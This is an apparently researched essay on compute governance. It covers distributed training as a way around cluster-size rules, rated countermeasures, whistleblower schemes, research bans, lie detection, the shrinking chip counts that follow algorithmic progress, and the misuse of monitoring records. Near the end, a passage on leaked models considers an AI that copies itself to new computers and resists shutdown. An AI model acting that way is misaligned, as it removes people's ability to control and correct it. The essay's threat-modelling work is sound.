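Finding every large data centre wouldn't be enough if people could train dangerous models without one. Developers might spread a training run over many small sites, or researchers might discover methods that need far fewer chips. Enforcers might then have to watch the networks that connect chips, or the people who know how to build AI, and either would bring monitoring closer to the general public.

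Distributed training means training one model on chips in many places, joined by ordinary networks. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that training runs done this way could escape rules based on the size of a chip cluster, even if the runs are above every existing or proposed compute threshold. The finding comes from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so it is least certain for the largest runs.

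### Monitoring the internet

One response would be to look for the data the scattered chips exchange. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see how much data a customer sends and roughly where it goes, but not what it contains. Rahman doubts this is enough to tell a distributed training run from ordinary use. To try, providers would have to analyse all their customers' records, which can reveal which services a person uses and when they are at home.

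Governments could instead cap bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Rahman rates this and five other countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them and how much they would burden people not involved in distributed training.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
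| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A bandwidth cap would require no surveillance, but it would have to keep household connections far below their present speeds, which would affect everyone who works from home or makes video calls. Rahman doesn't think governments could impose one in practice. Even if they could, a cap would work no better against private groups than a registry or a whistleblower programme, and less well than a registry against states. Traffic monitoring intrudes on all internet users and achieves almost nothing. A government that wanted to catch distributed training would therefore do better to track chips and encourage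 insiders to report it.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, not test results. Rahman works at MIRI, whose treaty relies on several of the highly rated measures, so those ratings may be too generous. The low rating for traffic monitoring is more convincing, because a treaty's supporters would welcome such monitoring if it worked. No measure rates above medium against a state.

MIRI has also tightened its own registration rule, which was originally based only on computing capacity. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced in April that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. That is the total for 16 H100s, and ordinary research workstations fall well below it. MIRI describes the loophole as closed, but according to Rahman's paper a month later,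 the rule doesn't make evasion impossible, only more expensive and spread over more sites. More sites need more staff, any of whom might report the project.

### Whistleblowers

The draft treaty would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, as well as relatives put at risk by the report. Governments would have to prevent employers from sacking or blacklisting them, and could not prosecute them or cancel their visas. Confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports would be void. Other countries would offer asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear inspection system has no such explicit protections. They cite a 1949 American law that admits up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and another from 1992 that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

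A large project is much harder to keep quiet than a small one. Suppose each staff member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 39 per cent with a staff of 50 and over 99 per cent with a staff of 500.

States can make exposure by a whistleblower far less likely. By the time Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, its staff had probably worked several hundred thousand person-years. At a rate of one decisive report per 300,000 person-years, a secret project with 500 staff would have a less than 0.2 per cent chance of being exposed each year. Asylum might raise that rate, but only among people who can leave the country. The contrast helps explain why Rahman rates whistleblowing high against companies and low against states.

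A report of a secret project may not lead to an inspection. Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own project. The other would still have its intelligence services, and would probably be suspicious of a refusal.

Scher and colleagues are unsure whether to pay whistleblowers, since other governments may see the payments as rewarding citizens for betraying their country. Rahman favours paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving informants 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would do the same for breaches of chip export controls. Rewards drawn from penalties work better for exposing companies than states, because a government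 that cheats on a treaty is unlikely to pay a fine.

Whistleblower schemes don't require the authorities to watch anybody, but they encourage colleagues to watch one another, and a generous reward will attract some mistaken or malicious reports. These drawbacks are small compared with those of the alternatives, and would mainly affect people who work with AI chips.

### Following the money

Secret training also leaves a financial trail. Rahman expects that, in a market economy, investigators would notice private purchases of hardware on the scale needed, and suggests auditing organisations suspected of hiding purchases. This approach is modelled on anti-money-laundering work, in which investigators look for people who split a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting rule.

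An audit of one suspected company intrudes on few people. The money-laundering controls used as a comparison are more intrusive, because they collect information on a great many innocent customers. American banks file around 20 million reports a year on cash transactions above $10,000. A compute regime could use a much narrower version, limited to sellers of AI chips and servers, and the registry would already hold most of the necessary information. Financial records would be least useful against a state that could hide the spending in a military budget.

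### Restricting research

All of these measures concern hardware. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict ideas, because AI can improve through better methods as well as through more computing power.

Their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- distributed training, and other methods designed to get around the compute thresholds;
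- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would class each topic as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor the work, or prohibited. For prohibited topics, the ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing as well as research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change these boundaries at once, which could make a researcher's legal project illegal. The change could last up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval.

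Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. Scher and colleagues leave the penalties to national law but say these may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

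Other countries would want proof that these agencies were doing their job. The draft suggests three ways to provide it:

- American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in a related area. The researcher's own government could sit in.
- The technical body would monitor where these people work.
- The United States and China would place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

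The amount of surveillance a research ban requires depends on which parts of it a government enforces. A ban on publishing needs very little, because published papers are public. Funding is also fairly easy to check. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with these two, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. But to stop people from doing the research in private, a government would need to know what they were working on, and perhaps what was on their computers.

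### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues argue that this is manageable because few people can advance the field. They added up the contributors listed for six leading models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The essential group may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a leading model.

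| Group | Estimated number | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to the leading models | Hundreds | Fewer than 1 in 8 million |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 1 in 800, if 10 million |

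The first two rows cover a small part of one profession. The draft also covers people in "adjacent areas", so the total depends heavily on how officials interpret that phrase. Including everyone who attends the main conferences would raise the total fourteenfold. The people most likely to be listed also aren't necessarily the ones to worry about. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could explore a new approach to AI without attracting much notice, and some of them might never have worked for a well-known company. A list of people would also leave out AI systems that can do the research themselves.

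### The comparison with nuclear staff

Governments already watch some professions closely. An American who wants access to nuclear weapons secrets needs a clearance. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and interview people who know the applicant. Staff who handle the weapons themselves also have yearly medical and psychological reviews and random drug tests. The duty to keep the secrets continues after people leave the job. Around four million people hold US security clearances of some kind, so a system for 5,000 AI researchers, or even 70,000, would be much smaller.

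The checks on nuclear staff are far from ubiquitous surveillance. Staff know the rules before they apply, and anyone who dislikes the rules can choose another career. The checks reach some outsiders, such as relatives and friends, but they don't require the government to monitor the public. The MIRI measures are milder in some respects, since interviews and employment records reveal less than a full investigation of someone's private life.

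AI researchers would have less choice, though. Many entered the field when it was open, and the draft would let foreign officials question them about work that was legal when they did it. Many would also lose their jobs under a ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Paying researchers to do other work is less intrusive than following them, and it removes one reason to join a secret project.

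Nuclear secrets are less dangerous on their own than a method for training dangerous AI with very little computing power would be. A bomb needs scarce material, while a researcher who knew such a method might need only a computer. A leak would therefore do more damage, and officials would have more reason to watch the people who knew the method.

### Freedom of inquiry

The most obvious objection is that governments shouldn't decide what people may study. American law already does this for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Nobody knows whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

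Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. Until 1996 the United States controlled strong encryption as a weapon, and over the decades it has put secrecy orders on hundreds of patent applications in the field. Encryption software spread around the world anyway. It was useful to businesses and easy to copy, as AI methods are.

A ban could also damage the research that its supporters want to protect. The same discovery often makes AI both safer and more useful. For example, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and the technique helped turn language models into successful commercial chatbots. Cautious scientists might avoid any subject close to what is banned, particularly if officials could change the rules without warning. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether a company or a government was telling the truth about its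 models.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say the rules should be as narrow as possible. Their main defence is that if methods kept improving, dangerous training would eventually be possible on consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those, and think it would be wrong to try. On this view, watching a few thousand specialists would make it unnecessary to watch everyone else.

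This is a serious argument, but it works only if the restrictions hold. If a few people could make the crucial discovery in private and pass it on, the public would lose the benefits of the banned research and still face the wider monitoring. Scientists might cooperate more than that suggests. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But those were temporary limits on their own work, and AI researchers are much more divided about whether their field is dangerous.

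### Plan A, an open alternative

Some people who share MIRI's fears would rather publish AI research than suppress it. *AI 2040*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes one such approach, Plan A. The project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about a race to superintelligence. Plan A is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, not a prediction. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, describe the aim as about a decade of slower and more transparent development.

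Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. AI companies keep training better models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when the models are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

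Plan A assumes that some cheating will succeed. The group estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country which hid the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The hidden 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted, enough to pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour. This is tolerable under Plan A because the legal projects would have far more computing power than the hidden one. MIRI's plan has no legal projects to stay ahead, so a similar number of hidden chips would be much more dangerous.

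The plan's "total research transparency" requires companies to publish their methods. This would let outsiders check how a model was trained and give companies less reason to race for an advantage they couldn't keep. Someone running a secret project could read the published methods too, so the plan slows the discovery of new methods and relies more on adding chips, which a secret project can't copy.

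A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement calls this a fatal weakness, because someone may publish a method that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The commenter would let only researchers with security clearances learn about advanced methods, after checks that they lead stable lives, would be hard to blackmail and aren't political extremists. Under this proposal, passing the knowledge on would be a serious crime, and Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories, as would American officials in Chinese ones.

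One of the plan's authors replied that this might have benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another commenter said that if both governments had such a method, each could use it secretly, so secrecy wouldn't keep the agreement stable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises other parts of the plan but supports its openness, arguing that people can't understand what is happening in AI without "open, reproducible AI science".

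Openness is better for free inquiry and needs less monitoring of individuals, since researchers would have no forbidden ideas to hide. But it can't last if methods keep improving. Alexander says that once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide enough of it to cheat undetected. Stopping such progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", so Plan A is meant to finish its work before that point. The group also describes a Plan S, a near-total halt in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning. Forbidden AI research would be much harder to define and police than cloning, however, because it is difficult to separate from ordinary software engineering.

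### Lie detection

Chip audits can't show what a rival's leaders intend or what its scientists have discovered. The researcher Carl Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compared controlling intelligent software with controlling nuclear weapons. Sceptics were already arguing then that competition between countries would defeat any regulation. Shulman (2011) added that a small lead in AI research might give a country an enormous military advantage, and that a treaty would face additional barriers to verification and enforcement. If a small secret matters that much, each side will want unusually deep access to the other.

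In Plan A's scenario, lie detectors become reliable in 2037. Leaders and company executives can then prove that they aren't running a secret AI project, and anyone who refuses a test has to explain why. By 2040, these tests and better ways to audit AI systems make both countries confident that no hidden project exists. The agreement doesn't depend on lie detectors at the start. Plan A says, with less confidence, that investigators would probably find a large secret project without them.

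With a reliable lie detector, questioning a few of the right officials could replace searches of thousands of buildings, and the public would hardly notice. But the polygraph, today's standard lie detector, is not nearly good enough. It records signs of stress, such as sweating and changes in breathing, which honest people also show. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through an example in which a polygraph screens 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set it to catch eight of the ten, about 1,600 innocent people also fail. Determined liars can also pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while spying for Moscow.

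A much more accurate machine would still flag many innocent people if cheats were rare. The table shows what would happen if governments tested 5,000 researchers, five of whom worked on a secret project. The first row uses the error rates from the polygraph example, and the other rows use hypothetical rates.

| Cheats who fail | Honest people who fail | Cheats caught | Honest people accused | Chance that someone who fails is a cheat |
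|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 4 | 800 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Governments could reduce the harm by treating a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Retesting people would have limited benefit, because anxiety, or whatever else made an honest person fail the first time, may well make them fail again.

Even a perfect lie detector would show only what a person believes, so a government that expected its ministers to be tested could keep a secret project from them. The other side could respond by testing people who would have to know, such as those in charge of military budgets, electricity and chip purchases, but it would need to know whom to ask. It would also need to trust the detector. The AI Futures Project hopes for open-source lie detectors, which both sides could examine. As with chips, they would still have to check that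 the device matched the published design.

Reliable lie detection would affect few people if governments used it only on leaders and senior officials, but it would intrude on those people more deeply than any other measure because it would expose what they think. It would also be hard to keep voluntary, because once honest people could easily prove their innocence, refusing the test would look like an admission of guilt. A government that had the technology for verifying treaties could also use it to test people's loyalty.

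## How the monitoring must widen as AI becomes cheaper to train

If inspectors only have to catch very large training runs, they don't need to monitor most people. That may change, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. To keep preventing that capability, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, which far more people own.

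### A worked example

Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply, is just enough to produce a dangerous model today. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so this is only a convenient starting point. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, a plausible figure for a large run, one H100 would perform about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP in 180 days, so the developer would need

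10^26 / (6.2 × 10^21) ≈ 16,000 chips

If better methods cut the computing needed by a factor g each year, the number of chips needed after t years is

N = N0 / g^t

where N0 is the 16,000 needed at the start. Rearranging this gives the time until N chips are enough:

t = ln(N0 / N) / ln(g)

| H100s needed | Years at g = 1.5 | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
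| 100 | 12.5 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 17 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 24 | 8.8 | 2.4 |

Many published estimates of g are near 3, and the highest is 60. The figure of 1.5 is an assumption about what research restrictions might achieve, since nobody has tried them.

An H100 has roughly three to ten times the capacity of a high-end gaming graphics card, so at g = 3 a powerful gaming PC would be enough one or two years after a single H100 was. Most home computers are much weaker and would take longer. (This ignores memory, which might stop one machine from training a large model efficiently.)

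If a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, ten times the starting assumption, everything in the g = 3 column happens only about two years later. A developer willing to train for two years instead of 180 days would need a quarter of the chips, which would bring the dates in that column forward by more than a year.

Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At g = 3, the capacity of 16 H100s would cost a little under $100,000 by the time it was enough, down from about $500,000. The capacity of one H100 would cost about $3,000 by the time that was enough.

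### What still works at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Searching for buildings by satellite is the first method to fail. It becomes unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100s, and the run in the example drops below that size after about five months at g = 3, or fourteen months at g = 1.5.

| H100s | Cost in 2025 | Likely owners | What still works |
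|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | $500 million | Large technology companies, governments | Nearly everything, including satellites |
| 1,000 | $30 million | Cloud companies, national laboratories, a few universities | Chip registry, informants, power records as supporting evidence |
| 100 | $3 million | University computing centres, start-ups | Chip registry, sometimes informants |
| 16 | $500,000 | University departments, small firms | Chip registry |
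| 1 | $30,000 | Research groups, a few individuals | Registry of new chips, controls built into them |
| Gaming PC | A few thousand dollars | Households | Inspection of private computers, or software installed on them |

The owners are rough guesses based on price, but there is some evidence for the universities. The smallest of the four sites that Clymer's satellite program missed was a university cluster drawing half a megawatt, enough for around 500 H100s. At g = 3, the example reaches that size in just over three years. A site with 100 H100s needs only a packaged air-conditioning unit, a type that Koopmanschap and Barten say is on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

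Tracking chips from the factory loses much less of its effectiveness as training gets cheaper, because it follows each chip individually. Stealing enough chips in transit does get easier as the number needed falls, and a secret chip factory might eventually become feasible. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the small data centres it would supply. They also expect the monitoring of declared sites to keep working at low thresholds, though at a higher cost.

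The number of inspectors needed could rise steeply. With random sampling of the kind Shavit proposed, and about 20 million chips in the world, 15 inspectors would be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Enforcing a limit of 10^23 FLOP, which the example reaches after 6.3 years at g = 3, would take 15,000, and more if the world's stock of chips kept growing.

A registry of AI chips would not help once gaming PCs were powerful enough to train the AI being policed, because people buy consumer graphics processors in shops to play games, and nobody keeps a list of the owners. In Bostrom's terms, the ingredients would then be more like glass and batteries than plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics processors out of their analysis.

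Governments can avoid some of this widening by starting with a broad rule. Scher and Thiergart write that the amount of monitored computing has to "expand (or begin large)". The MIRI draft begins large, with a register that covers any group of more than 16 H100s. The register would include universities and small firms from the first day, but in the example it wouldn't have to widen for 6.3 years at g = 3. The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That limit would need lowering sooner, because it is a hundredth of the assumed danger level, a margin that lasts 4.2 years at g = 3 and 11 years at g = 1.5.

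Existing laws, by contrast, face pressure to raise their thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the largest training runs keep growing and the law is supposed to single out the most advanced models. A law with that aim can keep raising its threshold and continue to affect only a few companies, whereas a ban on a fixed capability has to lower its threshold as the computing power needed to reach that capability falls.

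### How fast methods are improving

The evidence for a figure near 3 is fairly consistent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that all fall between about 3 and 4. They come from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of open-model prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing power needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached. This is the right measure for a ban, because someone training in secret may only need to repeat what others have done. But 60 comes from just one way of averaging the data, and the median is 16. Scher expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to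 200. At 20, the run in the example would shrink to 16 chips in 2.3 years.

These numbers may make newer models look better than they are. Developers are more likely to have tuned them for the tests, and the test questions are more likely to have leaked into their training data. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the computing from training to inference.

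There is also evidence that progress could be much slower for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help large runs more than small ones. Most of the other innovations the researchers tested help about equally at any size, but MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same team, puts their combined effect at less than a factor of ten.

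If that is right, a constant g is too simple. A tenfold gain over a decade is 1.26 times a year, and at that rate the run in the example would take 30 years to shrink to 16 chips. A ban on large runs might slow progress even without restrictions on research, because many of the gains came from training at larger scale. However, the result relies on extrapolation and concerns only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from its data. Developers now get much of their improvement from later phases.

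How long governments have to prepare depends on which estimate is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that, if progress is fast enough, novices will be able to train a model that can help them make biological weapons soon after the first such model appears. With a g of 1.26, governments would have decades.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Most of these estimates describe a period when people did nearly all the research. That is changing, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards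 Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

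Estimating the possible effect on the worked example requires separating better methods from bigger training runs. Models improve through both, so if AI has doubled the overall pace of improvement through better methods alone, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

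If progress is k times as fast, g becomes g^k and every time in the table is divided by k. Progress two to three times as fast would raise a g of 3 to between 9 and 27. Sixteen chips would then be enough after 2.1 to 3.1 years instead of 6.3, and one chip after 2.9 to 4.4 years instead of 8.8.

Someone training in secret probably wouldn't benefit that quickly, because the new methods belong to a company with good commercial reasons not to share them. They would have to leak, or someone else would have to rediscover them. But Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound as better models make researchers even faster.

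### Once a dangerous model exists

Cheaper training would widen the monitoring over several years, but Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model that already exists could widen it overnight. He notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a dangerous model existed, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would have to monitor inference on any machine that could hold a copy.

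Such a machine could be small. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold a model of that size, and the MIRI draft lets people own 16 without registering them. In the worked example, the number of chips needed falls from 16,000 to 13 in about six and a half years at g = 3. A leak of the weights would have much the same effect as soon as someone copied the file.

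Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Ordinary training creates many copies across many chips and at many stages. Even tamper-proof logs might not show that someone had extracted the weights by measuring signals from the hardware, and the developer would be in the best position to do that. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks governments would at least need to monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for theft, though a copy might have been moved elsewhere before they started.

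The amount of monitoring would then depend on how far the model had spread. The authorities might stop it from spreading if only a few people had it, but once anyone could download it, preventing people from running it could be effectively impossible. Barnett also considers a dangerous model that could copy itself to new computers and resist attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but even these might fail.

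Inspectors could monitor inference by looking for forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, which would require people or software to examine what users were doing. Or they could check that each chip ran only approved models. This would reveal much less about users, but it would still have to cover every machine capable of running a dangerous model, and someone would have to decide which models to approve.

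How dangerous a leaked model would be on a dozen chips depends on what it is used for. Guiding a person through making a pathogen might take very little computing, while speeding up AI research takes far more. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies can use something like 10,000 times as much computing to run their models as outsiders do. Barnett allows that some dangerous uses may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

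How soon inference monitoring becomes necessary also depends on which models count as dangerous. Barnett includes both models that could cause a catastrophe themselves and models that could substantially help to develop a catastrophic successor. A model that has helped to double the pace of progress at a leading company arguably already meets that definition. If so, training limits alone may no longer be enough, at least for the companies that hold such models.

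### The case for acting early

Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because restricting training is much easier than restricting inference. Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he would rather governments acted too soon than too late. For now he recommends preparations rather than a halt. Governments would find existing chips, require location checks on new ones, and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent chips over the cloud instead. They would also keep chip-making concentrated, fund better monitoring, and track what new models can do.

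The worked example supports the argument for acting quickly. One year of progress at g = 3 shrinks the run as much as 2.7 years at g = 1.5. If governments introduced a ban and research restrictions today that held g to 1.5, they would have 17 years before 16 chips were enough for the run. If they waited three years while methods improved at g = 3, the run would shrink to about 600 chips, and the same restrictions would then leave less than nine years. At g = 60, a one-year delay would use up ten of the 17 years.

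Acting early on chips achieves much less without research restrictions. It could prevent a leak by stopping the model from being trained, which is the strongest part of Barnett's case, but it would do little to stop training from getting cheaper. At g = 3, the MIRI register would have to cover smaller groups of chips after 6.3 years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that the research needed to end a halt safely could take decades. To keep the requirement above 16 chips for 30 years, governments would have to hold g to 1.26 throughout.

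That equals a tenfold gain per decade, so it might be achievable if most algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs. If g would otherwise be 20, restrictions would have to eliminate more than nine-tenths of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has shown that interviewing researchers and limiting publication could do this, particularly if the AI models people are still allowed to use can do some of the research.

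Barnett accepts that a halt of more than a few months would probably require some research restrictions. He also considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of hardware only difficult to reverse. Yet his recommendations for today concentrate on hardware, information and diplomacy, and include no limits on research. This makes them cheaper and easier to accept, but it leaves out algorithmic progress, which does most to determine how long narrow monitoring would last.

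### Whether narrow control can stay narrow

Some critics think AI can't be controlled without controlling computing in general. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* that AI isn't a separate technology but a varied set of applications that run on a worldwide system of chips, networks, data and software. *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), an earlier version of his argument, says that governing those applications would require "systemic awareness of nearly all manifestations of computing". It would mean controls on semiconductors, data, cloud companies, the internet and software, and Mueller warns that the resulting centralisation of power could backfire on those who proposed the controls.

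Mueller's objection is wrong at the start of the worked example, when a training run needs 16,000 AI chips. Hardly anyone owns this type of processor, and the run needs a building with an unusual amount of power and cooling, so inspectors could ignore almost every computer in the world. They also wouldn't need a definition of AI that covered spam filters and chess programs, because a compute threshold applies only to very large training runs. Mueller's objection is aimed at attempts to govern AI applications in general, where it is much stronger.

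By the end of the example, Mueller is largely right. When one H100 is enough, and a gaming PC soon will be, AI hardware can no longer be usefully distinguished from other computers. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long narrow control would last. At g = 60 it would last about two years, which is hardly long enough to negotiate a treaty, while at g = 1.5 it could last more than two decades. A leaked model would end it much sooner at any rate of progress, since running a model is the kind of ordinary computing Mueller has in mind.

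The proposed rules have already begun to widen. MIRI added its memory limit to deal with distributed training, and Koopmanschap and Barten also list export controls on non-AI chips among the draft's measures. Both are modest steps that address gaps a narrower rule would have left open.

Governments would not have to keep widening the monitoring. When a narrow rule stopped working, they could let it lapse and accept the risk, or try to have safer AI ready by then, as under Plan A. Mueller's argument shows that narrow control may not be able to prevent a capability indefinitely, but it doesn't show that governments that count chips will eventually search homes.

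Research restrictions would delay that choice and leave the owners of ordinary computers alone for longer. In the example, reducing g from 3 to 1.5 adds about 15 years before a single H100 is enough. But the restrictions would also extend control from hardware to software, as Mueller predicts, because officials would have to decide from the start which programming methods people could develop, teach and publish.

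## How a monitoring system could be turned to authoritarian ends

A government or company could abuse a system for policing compute by using the system's ordinary powers, such as reading a register or refusing a licence, against its critics or competitors. Supporters of compute governance acknowledge this risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues for regulating AI through its chips, but warns that the same controls could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

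Capture could happen by at least five routes, which use different powers and need different accomplices.

| Route | Power it uses | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what others compute | Access to registers, customer records or chip logs | A few officials, or one intelligence agency |
| Denying chips or licences to opponents | Control over sales, cloud accounts or the keys that let chips run | Whoever signs the licences, or a chip or cloud company |
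| Exempting one state or firm | Authority to grant exceptions or overlook violations | The exempt developer and those who inspect it |
| Using the treaty as cover | The duty to search for hidden chips | One government, its police and compliant courts |
| Letting incumbents shape the rules | Expert advice and lobbying | Companies and the officials who rely on them |

### Reading what others compute

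This route starts with records collected for a good reason. Ansari describes identity checks in which cloud companies would record a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. An official or a spy agency could then search those records for another purpose without the customer or the cloud company knowing. A ruling party might learn that a newspaper had rented chips to analyse leaked documents. A foreign government would probably care more about military data centres.

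The United States did something similar with telephone records. Phone companies log who called whom, and for how long, to bill customers. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect these logs in bulk. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under a law that let investigators demand records relevant to a terrorism inquiry, on the theory that everybody's calls were relevant. The court allowed searches only for numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed that test.

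Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the public in June 2013 by leaking a court order. A federal oversight board reported the next year that it knew of no threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. The board saw no evidence of bad faith, so this isn't an example of a government spying on its opponents to stay in power. But the collection went far beyond what the law allowed, and it lasted 14 years in a democracy with independent courts and a free press. Cloud billing records closely resemble the phone records the NSA collected, since companies already keep them and they show who did what and when.

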